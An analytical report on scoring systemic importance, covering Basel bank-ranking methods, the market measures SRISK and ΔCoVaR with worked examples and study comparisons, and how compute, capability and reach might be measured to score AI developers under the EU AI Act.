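Adding up the banks' ranks in each category is quicker than pairwise comparison and avoids cycles, but the order of two banks can then depend on a third. In one of the Handbook's examples, four countries are ranked on seven indicators, and the totals put them in the order a, b, c, d. Removing d changes the order of the other three to c, b, a. A bank could therefore lose its place because supervisors had dropped a smaller bank from the sample. The Handbook reports that such reversals are less likely with pairwise comparison, though they can still happen.

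The choice of method also changes rankings in real data. The Handbook ranks 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index by three methods, with equal weights in each. South Korea comes fifth under addition, ninth under pairwise comparison and sixteenth under the geometric mean. Its patent figures are very high, but its figures for royalties and internet use are far below those of the other leading countries. Belgium comes fourteenth under addition, seventeenth under pairwise comparison and ninth under the geometric mean.

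The greatest difficulty with using a ranking to set capital requirements is that it doesn't show how far apart the banks are. Basel's surcharge rises by half a percentage point for most 100-point steps in a bank's score, but the gap between fourth and fifth place could reflect a trivial difference in harm or an enormous one. A regulator could attach fixed surcharges to fixed numbers of places, but some bank would then always be in the top group, even if every bank had halved the damage it could do.

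Comparing each bank with a fixed benchmark instead of with other banks would avoid that problem and prevent cycles. The regulator could set a level for each category and add up the weights of the categories in which a bank exceeds it. The Handbook describes a similar method, which counts the indicators on which a country is well above or below the average, and notes that it ignores the size of the difference. With a benchmark of 500 points for substitutability, JPMorgan's 1,168 points in 2014 would have counted the same as a score of 501.

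## What SRISK and ΔCoVaR say about the Basel ranking and its weights

Regulators choosing weights and formulas have no record of the damage that bank failures cause, but share prices might help them estimate it. If investors expect a bank's collapse to hurt the wider economy, other companies' shares should fall when the bank's shares plunge. SRISK and ΔCoVaR are two of the most widely used measures of systemic risk that economists have built from share prices. Both use public data, can be updated daily and need no categories or weights.

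### SRISK: what a market crash would do to a bank

Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle designed SRISK to estimate how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the stock market, usually 40 percent over six months. The bank's debt stays the same in the crash, but the market value of its shares, its equity, falls by a percentage called the long-run marginal expected shortfall (LRMES). The bank's assets are then worth its debt plus its remaining equity, and it needs capital equal to a fraction k of those assets, normally 8 percent. Its shortfall is

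k × (debt + equity after the crash) − equity after the crash

which rearranges to

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − LRMES)

Suppose a bank has €900 billion of debt and shares worth €60 billion, and the shares would lose half their value in a crash. The bank would be left with €30 billion of equity and €930 billion of assets. Eight percent of €930 billion is €74.4 billion, so the bank would be €44.4 billion short of capital. A negative result means the bank would have capital to spare, and rankings usually treat it as zero.

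The difficult part is estimating LRMES, because the market rarely falls by 40 percent. Analysts model how the bank's shares and the market move together from day to day, then simulate six months of trading. A common shortcut starts from the marginal expected shortfall (MES), the average loss on the bank's shares on the market's worst days:

LRMES = 1 − e^(−18 × MES)

A bank whose shares lose 3.85 percent on those days has an LRMES of 50 percent.

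SRISK rises with size, since doubling a bank's debt and equity doubles its shortfall, but it also depends heavily on how the bank funds itself. If the bank in the example had the same €960 billion of assets but €150 billion of equity and €810 billion of debt, it would keep €75 billion of equity after the crash and need only €70.8 billion, so its SRISK would be zero. Its failure would still leave as many clients without services, and its Basel score would be about the same. SRISK therefore combines the damage a failure would do with the chance that the bank gets into trouble, and the Basel Committee deliberately leaves out that chance. A surcharge based on SRISK would also shrink as the bank raised capital to meet it.

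### ΔCoVaR: how the market does when a bank is in distress

The two measures differ mainly in the direction of stress. SRISK estimates the loss at one bank when the whole market crashes, while ΔCoVaR, which Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed, estimates the loss in the whole market when one bank is in distress.

It builds on value at risk (VaR), a loss that an investment rarely exceeds. If the market's 99 percent daily VaR is 3 percent, it loses more than 3 percent on about one day in a hundred. CoVaR is the market's VaR when a particular bank is in a given state, and ΔCoVaR is the difference between two such states:

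ΔCoVaR = market's VaR when the bank is in distress − market's VaR when the bank is in its median state

Distress here means a day as bad as the bank's own worst day in a hundred.

A technique called quantile regression provides the estimate. Imagine a chart with a dot for each trading day, where the horizontal axis shows the return on the bank's shares and the vertical axis shows the market's return. Ordinary regression draws a line through the middle of the dots, which gives the average market return for each return on the bank's shares. Quantile regression at the 1st percentile draws a line near the bottom of the cloud, with about 1 percent of the dots below it. It does this by counting the gap to a dot below the line as 99 times as costly as an equal gap to a dot above. The line shows how bad a very bad day for the market is, given what happened to the bank. Its slope, β, is the amount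 by which that very bad day gets worse for each extra percentage point the bank's shares lose. Then

ΔCoVaR = β × (the bank's loss on its worst day in a hundred − its loss on a median day)

If β is 0.3 and the bank's shares lose 6 percent on its day of distress and nothing on its median day, ΔCoVaR is 1.8 percentage points. A market VaR of 2 percent on the bank's median day would rise to 3.8 percent on its day of distress.

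To check the Basel score, Busch and colleagues estimated the measure from three years of prices at a time, or about 750 trading days. With so few days, only seven or eight dots lie below the line, and the slope depends largely on a few days.

They chose ΔCoVaR over SRISK because it is closer to the Committee's definition of systemic importance. ΔCoVaR takes the bank's distress as given and measures what happens elsewhere. But the regression cannot show whether the bank pulled the market down or bad economic news hit both at once. A lender whose shares plunge whenever a recession looks likely will have a high ΔCoVaR even if its failure would do little harm.

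### How far the rankings agree

Busch and colleagues compared the two rankings for 73 listed banks from the Basel sample, using the scores for 2014 to 2018. They converted ΔCoVaR into a score as Basel does, by taking each bank's share of the total. They also compared the official list of systemically important banks with an equally long list of the banks with the highest ΔCoVaR scores.

| | Without three Chinese banks | With them |
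|---|---|---|
| Correlation of ΔCoVaR with the Basel score | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| With size | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| With interconnectedness | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| With substitutability | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| With complexity | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| With cross-jurisdictional activity | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Overlap between the two lists of banks | 58% | 52% |

A correlation of 0.30 means the Basel score accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in ΔCoVaR. The overlap of 58 percent overstates the agreement, because the official list covers a large part of the sample and picking the same number of banks at random would give an overlap of roughly 40 percent.

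The three Chinese banks (Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of China) had a negative β in most years, meaning the market's very bad days were milder when these banks' shares fell. Busch and colleagues reject the literal implication that the failure of one of the world's largest banks would be good for the world economy, and they leave the three banks out of their main results. They suspect the negative values come from using the MSCI World index, which covers only developed markets, to represent the global economy.

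Leaving the banks out is reasonable, but the results for the other banks may be distorted too. The error was easy to spot because the result was absurd, whereas a smaller distortion would be mistaken for a real result. Ten banks would have made the ΔCoVaR list at least three times without being on the official one, and seven of them are American or Canadian. American companies dominate the MSCI World index, which presumably makes North American banks look more important than they are.

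Some individual ΔCoVaR results are also hard to believe. In the 2018 scores, ΔCoVaR ranks the Nordic bank Nordea first, JPMorgan 21st and Deutsche Bank 54th, while the Basel score ranks JPMorgan first and Deutsche Bank fourth.

The market ranking is unstable too. A bank's ΔCoVaR score had a correlation of only 0.62 with its score a year earlier, compared with 0.99 for the Basel score, even though consecutive estimates shared two of their three years of price data. Using a bank's whole price history raises the year-to-year correlation to 0.96 but lowers the rank correlation with the Basel score from 0.28 to 0.20. Busch and colleagues tried three other versions, with different control variables, a bank index or a less extreme definition of distress. None agreed much better with Basel on average, but individual banks' ranks changed considerably between versions. A regulator that based surcharges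 on ΔCoVaR would have to explain to a bank why its requirement depended on these modelling choices.

The results give the Basel list some support. Busch and colleagues found that banks on the list had a higher average ΔCoVaR than other banks throughout 2007 to 2018. The gap narrowed after 2011, when the rules began, but other changes could explain that.

### Why versions that include size agree better

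ΔCoVaR is a percentage of the market's value, so a bank's own size does not enter the formula. Jiron, Passmore and Werman (2021), in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, multiplied it by the market value of the bank's shares to get a figure in dollars. Dollar ΔCoVaR is clearly associated with the Basel score before the cap on substitutability, rising by about 49 percent for each extra 100 points. Part of this relationship is built in, because banks with valuable shares tend to be large, and so tend to have high Basel scores.

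Jiron and colleagues also looked for a jump in dollar ΔCoVaR at a score of 150, which they propose as the cut-off in place of 130, and found no significant one. The surcharge jumps at the cut-off, but this evidence suggests that investors do not distinguish sharply between the banks on the list and those just below it.

To turn the measure into surcharges, they used the Committee's principle that a listed bank's probability of failure, multiplied by the damage its failure would do, should equal the same product for a reference bank, the most important one the authorities would let fail. A bank whose failure would do twice as much damage as the reference bank's therefore needs enough capital to make its failure half as likely. On the curve that best fits the existing surcharges, the failure of JPMorgan, with 565 uncapped points, would do about 2.6 times as much damage as the reference bank's.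 With dollar ΔCoVaR, it would do about 5.3 times as much.

| Bank | Surcharge in their 2018 data | Surcharge based on dollar ΔCoVaR |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 2.5% | 5.81% |
| Citigroup | 2.0% | 3.53% |
| HSBC | 2.0% | 3.51% |
| ING | 1.0% | 0.22% |
| State Street | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| Royal Bank of Canada | 1.0% | 0.05% |

The average surcharge would fall by only 0.13 percentage points, but the burden would shift heavily towards the banks at the top of the list. This fits the argument that damage rises faster than the score, but supports it only weakly, because Jiron and colleagues assumed a curve that gets steeper as it rises and used the data only to estimate how steep it is.

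The Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, compared several measures of systemic importance for American banks in *Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* (2017). It ranked 27 banks with more than $50 billion in assets, using Basel scores for the end of 2015 and market data from September 2016. The table shows some of the ranks.

| Bank | Basel score | ΔCoVaR | SRISK | Bailout funds received, 2007–09 |
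|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Citigroup | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bank of America | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Goldman Sachs | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Wells Fargo | 5 | 4 | SRISK of zero | 4 |
| Morgan Stanley | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 7 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| State Street | 8 | 13 | 6 | 20 |
| Northern Trust | 9 | 21 | 14 | 21 |
| PNC | 11 | 7 | SRISK of zero | 8 |
| Capital One | 13 | 9 | 7 | 11 |

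The Office concluded that the market measures broadly confirm the eight American banks on the official list. That is a much closer match than Busch and colleagues found, and size probably explains much of the difference. According to the Office, total assets influence its ΔCoVaR figures most, while in the global data ΔCoVaR was almost unrelated to size.

One exception is Wells Fargo, which had assets of $1.9 trillion but no SRISK. The Office attributes this to the low volatility of its shares. Low volatility is good evidence that a bank is unlikely to run short of capital, but it is little guide to what would happen if the bank failed. The three custody banks, Bank of New York Mellon, State Street and Northern Trust, are also exceptions, ranking lower on ΔCoVaR than on the Basel score. The Office warns that market measures are unlikely to detect a lack of substitutes for a bank's services.

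The bailout column is the closest thing in the table to a record of events, and the banks at the top of the other rankings received the most money. But the column has the same flaw as SRISK, because bailouts depended on which banks ran into trouble as well as on how much harm their failure would have done.

Agreement has been modest in Indonesia too, where the regulator scores domestic banks with an adapted Basel method. Between 2015 and 2018, none of three market measures had a rank correlation above 0.47 with the regulator's ranking, and the highest for SRISK was 0.33. SRISK gave the steadiest ranking, perhaps because only about four of the listed banks had a nonzero SRISK in most years.

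### From share prices to weights

Even if a market measure ranks individual banks badly, it could still help to set the weights. Errors for individual banks might cancel out across a large sample, revealing which activities are associated with systemic importance. Passmore and von Hafften developed a four-step method for setting weights this way using SRISK, and Busch and colleagues repeated it with ΔCoVaR.

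The first step removes from each indicator the part that size explains. For custody, this leaves how far a bank's business is above or below what is normal for its size. The second step is the factor analysis described earlier, in which Busch and colleagues obtained three factors and dropped five indicators before using any share prices.

In the third step, a regression predicts the market measure from total exposures and the factors. The last step converts the coefficients into weights:

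weight = coefficient ÷ sum of all the coefficients

Busch and colleagues' coefficients were 0.0658 for total exposures, 0.1070 for activity abroad, 0.0504 for capital-market business, and 0.0253 for custody and payments, which add up to 0.2485. Each factor's weight is its coefficient divided by that sum, so the weight is 26.5 percent for total exposures (0.0658 ÷ 0.2485) and 43 percent for activity abroad. Each factor's weight is then split between its two indicators.

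| Indicators | Basel weight at the time | Using ΔCoVaR, without three Chinese banks | Using ΔCoVaR, with them | Using SRISK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 20% | 26.5% | 0% | Among the highest |
| Cross-jurisdictional claims and liabilities | 20% | 43% | 54% | Among the highest |
| Underwriting and over-the-counter derivatives | 13.3% | 20.3% | 33% | Zero |
| Custody and payments | 13.3% | 10.2% | 13% | Small and negative |
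| The other five | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | Four of the five dropped |

The last column is based on Busch and colleagues' description of the results in Passmore and von Hafften, who left this analysis out of the 2019 journal version. The results for both market measures favour activity abroad as an indicator. The SRISK results also favour size, which is unsurprising because SRISK is proportional to a bank's size if its funding and risk stay the same.

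The negative weights that SRISK produces for custody and payments wrongly imply that a bank becomes less systemically important by taking on more of the world's custody business. Passmore and von Hafften attribute this to investors expecting these activities to hold up better in a downturn. That is a good reason to think a custodian is less likely to fail, but the weights are supposed to reflect how much damage its failure would cause.

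The ΔCoVaR weights avoid that problem but rest on weak evidence. The regression explains only about 15 percent of the variation in ΔCoVaR, after a correction for the number of variables (adjusted R-squared of 0.153). Size is only weakly significant, and its weight falls from 26.5 percent to zero if the three Chinese banks return to the sample.

### A test with a known answer

A more basic difficulty with reading these percentages as measures of importance is that the method failed to recover known weights in a test. Busch and colleagues also ran it with the Basel score in place of ΔCoVaR, to check how far their sample explained the differences from the earlier study. The Basel score gives size and cross-jurisdictional activity a weight of 20 percent each, but the method returned 67 percent for size and 14 percent for cross-jurisdictional activity.

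The distortion comes largely from the first step, which removes size from the other indicators. As a result, the later regression attributes to size the effects of everything that large banks have in common. For example, if the damage from a failure depended only on a bank's activity abroad, and each extra point of size typically went with 0.9 points of activity abroad, size would predict damage quite well without causing any. The regression would give size a coefficient of 0.9 and activity abroad a coefficient of 1, which convert into weights of 47 and 53 percent instead of the correct 0 and 100.

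The formula in Busch and colleagues' appendix subtracts this overlap from the weight on size, but the published weights match the coefficients without the subtraction. Subtracting it would make a large difference, because their table of correlations implies that, among banks with the same amount of activity abroad, ΔCoVaR tends to be slightly lower for the larger ones. The case for raising the weight on size from 20 to 27 percent is therefore much weaker than it looks. The evidence for giving prominence to activity abroad is stronger, since it has the highest correlation with ΔCoVaR of any category, with or without the Chinese banks.

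The new weights would change little for most banks. Scores calculated with them have a rank correlation of 0.94 with the Basel scores and pick out 89 percent of the same banks. The Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk* (2017) shows that total exposures alone explain just over 90 percent of the variation in Basel scores among large American banks, so most reasonable weightings lead to similar results. State Street is an exception because it holds so many assets in custody. JPMorgan was more than 10 times as large in 2015, but its score was only about 3 times as high. Weights matter most for specialists like State Street, and market measures are least likely to detect the damage these banks could cause.

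### When more risk lowers the measure

Busch and colleagues also discuss a criticism of ΔCoVaR by Gunter Löffler and Peter Raupach, who found that a bank's ΔCoVaR can fall while the bank adds to the system's risk. This can happen when the bank's shares become more volatile for reasons specific to the bank, when they become more sensitive to the market, or when the bank's weight in the index grows. Löffler and Raupach warned that if regulators based capital requirements on ΔCoVaR, banks could lower theirs by growing or taking more risk.

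The first case is the easiest to work through. If returns follow a normal distribution, the bank's own volatility cancels out of the formula for ΔCoVaR, which becomes

ΔCoVaR = 2.33 × correlation between the bank and the market × market's volatility

Suppose a bank's daily return equals the market's return plus unrelated movements of its own, each with a standard deviation of 1 percent, and ignore the bank's small weight in the index. The bank's correlation with the market is 0.71, and its ΔCoVaR is 1.65 percent. If the standard deviation of the bank's own movements doubles, its shares become riskier, but the correlation drops to 0.45 and ΔCoVaR to 1.04 percent. By the formula, when returns are normal, ranking banks by ΔCoVaR is the same as ranking them by their correlation with the market.

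Busch and colleagues doubt that the perverse cases apply to the largest global banks, given how volatile their shares are. They also find it hard to believe that a bank would manage its share volatility to reduce its requirement. They add that the Basel score would still penalise growth and other capital rules would still penalise risk. These are good answers to the worry about incentives, but they assume that ΔCoVaR only supplements the existing rules.

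Their other reply is less convincing. They argue that the cases do not undermine ΔCoVaR as a measure of damage, because volatility relates to the probability of failure, while the Basel method measures the damage. But in the example ΔCoVaR falls by more than a third although the damage from a failure has not changed, which is an error if the aim is to measure damage alone.

### What a disagreement can show

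When the Basel score and a market measure disagree, default data can't show which is right. Jiron and colleagues point out that no such data exist for banks on the official list, because troubled banks of that size usually merge or receive substantial government support. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, for example, UBS took it over with help from the Swiss state, so nobody saw what an unassisted failure would have done.

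A low correlation between two scores does not alone show which one is inaccurate. If each score equals a bank's true importance plus an unrelated error, the correlation between the scores is the product of their correlations with true importance. A correlation of 0.30 could mean that both scores are mediocre, each correlating with true importance at about 0.55. It could also mean that the Basel score is excellent, at 0.9, and ΔCoVaR is poor, at 0.33, or the reverse.

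The instability of ΔCoVaR narrows the possibilities a little. If true importance hardly changes in a year, a measure with a year-to-year correlation of only 0.62 can have a correlation of at most 0.79, the square root of 0.62, with true importance. The limit is probably lower, because consecutive estimates share two years of prices and therefore some of the same errors. Even if ΔCoVaR reached 0.79, the Basel score's correlation with true importance could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1. The Basel score's stability doesn't show where in that range it falls, since a score can contain the same error every year.

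Passmore and von Hafften nevertheless used market valuations to estimate the error in the Basel score, and on that basis proposed lowering the cut-off from 130 points to 52. They appear to attribute most of the disagreement between the valuations and the score to errors in the score. If part of it comes from errors in the valuations, the score is more accurate than they estimate and the cut-off would not have to fall as far.

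The Basel score and the market measures may also miss the same risks, in which case even close agreement between them would be weak evidence. According to the Office of Financial Research, an operational failure in 1985 left the Bank of New York unable to pass on securities it had received for others, and the Federal Reserve had to lend it $23 billion. In 2016 JPMorgan announced that it would stop settling trades in government securities, which would leave Bank of New York Mellon as the only provider. The Office noted that this change would not raise Bank of New York Mellon's Basel score, and it did not expect market measures to pick up such risks.

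Another problem is that if investors expect a government to save a bank, share prices reflect only the damage that would remain after the rescue. Supervisors need to know the damage without a rescue, because the surcharge exists partly to make rescues unnecessary. Share prices may therefore understate importance most for the banks that investors most expect a government to save.

Busch and colleagues conclude that ΔCoVaR should not replace the Basel score but could prompt a closer look at banks that supervisors might otherwise miss. For example, Nordea ranked first by ΔCoVaR in 2018, when it was not on the official list. That would be a reason to investigate its links with other banks, but not a basis for setting its capital requirement. Even as a warning signal, ΔCoVaR works only for firms with traded shares. Busch and colleagues had to leave out 12 of the 85 banks they considered, including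 Rabobank and Crédit Mutuel, for lack of market data.

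## Measuring compute, reach and capability on scales that can be combined

The Basel score is based almost entirely on amounts of money, and zero euros of custody business means no custody business, so it makes sense to say that a bank has 5 percent of the world's total. A score for AI developers would have to combine less similar measures, such as the number of operations used to train a model, the number of people who use it and its test results. A share of the total has no meaning for some of these measures.

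### The criteria in the EU's AI Act

The nearest thing to an official list of indicators is Annex XIII of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The Act puts extra obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, if a model poses "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The European Commission can also designate other models, and Annex XIII lists seven criteria it must consider when doing so.

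| Point | Wording of the criterion | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | "the number of parameters of the model" | Compute |
| (b) | "the quality or size of the data set" | Compute |
| (c) | "the amount of computation used for training the model" | Compute |
| (d) | "the input and output modalities of the model" | Capability |
| (e) | "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model" | Capability |
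| (f) | "whether it has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach" | Reach |
| (g) | "the number of registered end-users" | Reach |

The third column is an interpretation, not part of the law. Annex XIII assigns no weights and does not say how many criteria a model must meet. The Commission therefore does not have to defend a formula, but a developer, unlike a bank, cannot work out its own result in advance. The only threshold is in point (f), which requires the Commission to presume a high impact once a model is available to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union".

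Unofficial copies of the annex can be unreliable. INNOQ's *Annex XIII* omits the business-user threshold and adds two criteria, on serious incidents and critical infrastructure, that are not in the law. Springlex's *Annex XIII* inserts a definition from elsewhere in the Act into its first sentence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, changing two other annexes and adding a new one, but it did not change Annex XIII.

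### Ratio and interval scales

Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but zero is set at an arbitrary point, so the ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale used. For example, 20°C is 100 percent higher than 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, a difference of 36 percent. Money, people and arithmetic operations are measured on ratio scales, where zero means "none" and one amount can meaningfully be called twice another.

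| Calculation | Ratio scale | Interval scale |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two values | Valid | Valid |
| Comparing two differences ("twice as big a gap") | Valid | Valid |
| Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation | Valid | Valid |
| Percentage difference between two values | Valid | Arbitrary |
| Share of a total | Valid | Arbitrary |
| Geometric mean | Valid | Arbitrary |

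In a weighted sum, moving the zero of one indicator adds the same number of points to every developer's total, so their order stays the same. But if a regulator has set a fixed cut-off, as Basel has at 130 points, the change may move some developers across it.

### Compute: a natural zero but little data

Developers know how many operations they used to train a model, and there are two ways to estimate the figure. One starts from the hardware:

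operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds of training

For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The other method starts from the model:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, so training it on 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

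*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of such estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both figures and that the regulator take their geometric mean, which is valid because compute has a natural zero.

A bigger disagreement can arise over which operations to count. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to generate each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting the self-play therefore makes its training compute more than 500 times as large. Erben and colleagues would count it, because the moves depended on the program's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model. They would leave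 out the compute used to produce data that other models could reuse. This distinction is sensible for comparing models, but a developer needs hardware to produce both kinds of data.

The AI Act uses training compute as an early sign of capability. It suits that purpose because a regulator can get an estimate before training starts and check it against the hardware. Larger training runs have also generally produced models that are better at predicting text. But Erben and colleagues report that the link between compute and capability has weakened. In one experiment, fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45 to 68 percent for about 2 percent more compute. Many newer models also improve their answers by computing for longer when someone asks a question, which training compute doesn't include.

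For these reasons, they recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a particular level of capability over time. This is a much less demanding use than using compute to calculate part of a developer's score.

Data are also scarce. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek was the only developer of the new reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training. A reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions "much more limited FLOP data for the closed models (especially for recent models)". FLOP data are counts of operations, and closed models are those whose parameters the developer keeps private. The closed frontier models of 2026 appear to have no public estimates of training compute. To score their developers, a regulator would have to make them report training compute, as bank supervisors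 make banks report exposures.

### The logarithm as a hidden weight

Suppose developer A trained its largest model with 10²⁷ operations and developer B with 10²⁶. A has 91 percent of their combined total and B has 9 percent. Researchers usually express compute as a base-10 logarithm, so each whole step is a tenfold increase. On that scale A has 27 and B has 26, a gap of only about 4 percent.

If the regulator turned those logarithms into shares, A would have 50.9 percent and B 49.1 percent. The gap between them would shrink from 82 percentage points to less than 2, so compute would contribute less than a fortieth as much to the difference in their final scores, even with its stated weight unchanged.

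Even the 4 percent depends on the unit. In multiples of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, A has 100 and B has 10, so their logarithms are 2 and 1 and A is 100 percent ahead. Taking logarithms turns a ratio scale into an interval scale, because a change of unit moves the zero. The difference between the two logarithms is 1 in either unit, so a regulator that uses logarithms should work with differences, not shares.

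Whether to use logarithms depends on what harm compute is meant to represent. Counting raw operations assumes that every operation adds the same harm, while taking logarithms assumes that every tenfold increase adds the same harm. Logarithms fit better if compute stands for capability, because models have tended to improve by roughly similar steps each time developers multiplied their compute by a given factor. Raw operations fit better if compute stands for the number of copies of a model that a developer can run at once, since twice the computing power runs twice as many copies.

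Measurement errors also matter more on a scale of shares than on a logarithmic scale. Overstating a developer's compute by a factor of 1.4 would raise its share of the total from 50 to 58 percent, but would add only about 0.15 to the logarithm, where a tenfold increase adds 1.

### Capability: plenty of data but no natural zero

Companies, universities and independent groups constantly test models' capability on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and publish the results. Each benchmark covers only a limited range of ability, however. Strong models all score close to 100 percent on an easy one, and weak models all score close to zero on a very hard one, so a score of zero does not mean that a model has no ability.

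Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that the following formula fits the results as closely as possible:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If α is 1, a model one unit better should score 73 percent, and a model two units better 88 percent. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests.

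The formula contains only the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and absolute values "meaningless by themselves".

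Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 on the index in September 2026. The table shows its lead over GPT-5 under three choices of zero point. The index positions of WinoGrande and GPT-4 are approximate conversions of the raw scores that Ho and colleagues published.

| Where zero is | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead | Astra's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own zero | 150 | 167 | 11% | 53% |
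| The difficulty of WinoGrande (about 87) | 63 | 80 | 27% | 56% |
| The capability of GPT-4 (about 125) | 25 | 42 | 68% | 63% |

The difference is 17 points in every row, and only the percentages and shares change. No row is more correct than the others. Basel's method converts every indicator into a share, so its result would depend on the range of numbers Epoch chose for convenience.

A geometric mean is no better, because moving the zero of the capability scale can reverse the order of two developers. Suppose developer A's best model scores 167 and 30 percent of all users are its customers, while developer B has 150 and 40 percent. With Epoch's zero, the geometric mean of capability and reach is 71 for A and 77 for B. With the zero at 125, it is 35 for A and 32 for B.

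Comparisons between differences are more reliable. In the raw scores, the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about four times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, and that ratio would be the same with any zero point and any unit. It still depends on the shape of the curve in the formula. Epoch AI says that 10 extra points should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

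One way to get a natural zero is to convert capability into time. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long people need to do the task. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the index corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. If that relationship still holds, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 means that its time horizon is about ten times as long. It is uncertain whether the relationship holds for models this far above the ones in the original data.

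The same lead could thus be 11 percent, 68 percent or tenfold, depending on how it is measured. Unlike the other two figures, the tenfold one does not depend on the choice of zero point. But it would be right for a score of systemic importance only if a model that can do tasks ten times as long could do ten times as much damage, which nobody has shown.

### What a capability index leaves out

Capability matters to a regulator mainly because a very able model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, or could do serious damage without anyone intending it. These dangers come from particular skills, which an index of general capability captures only to the extent that skills rise together. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. A model built for biology could therefore be more dangerous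 than its score suggests.

Even general-purpose models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index is probably closer to what a regulator needs than the general one.

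Developers can train models to do well on well-known benchmarks and can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI reduces the problem of selective reporting by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. *AI Measurement Science* makes the more basic criticism that people often design benchmarks without formal notions of validity, reliability or calibration. They may therefore not have checked whether a test measures the intended ability or gives consistent results.

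A capability score can also change while the model stays the same. Epoch's index drew on 41 benchmarks by June 2026, three more than in the original paper, and each new result can slightly shift the scores of other models. The changes are larger in the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, a drop of 13 percent.

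A regulator with a cut-off of 55 would have released OpenAI from its obligations because a private company had updated its tests. Freezing the tests would avoid this, but models would soon reach the top of the scale and become impossible to tell apart. Epoch's method works better with new tests because it estimates how hard each one is instead of simply averaging the results. Whenever the index changed, a regulator would still need to recalculate old scores so that every developer was scored on the same version.

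### Reach: who counts as a user

The main difficulty in measuring reach is deciding what to count. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues argue that if such indirect exposure counted, nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

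Under one proposal, companies would report how many registered users send more than a certain number of requests to a model each month. For services without registration, companies would count internet addresses, which is less accurate because one person can have several. They would also report customers who connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API).

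People who use a model through another company's product are hard to count. A travel company with a million customers might build its booking assistant on someone else's model, yet the model's developer would see only one user. Röttger and colleagues propose that the travel company report its own users and that the regulator add up the figures for each model. Some people would be counted more than once. The researchers expect the effect to be negligible, but the companies have not yet supplied the data needed to confirm this.

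Röttger and colleagues describe a gradual harm. If a chatbot used by millions leans towards one political view, repeats stereotypes or gets facts about climate change wrong, each conversation does little, but together they may change what a society believes. The model does not have to be especially capable. They think this harm is almost certainly happening already but is unlikely to be catastrophic. They support this with examples, not measurements of changed opinions.

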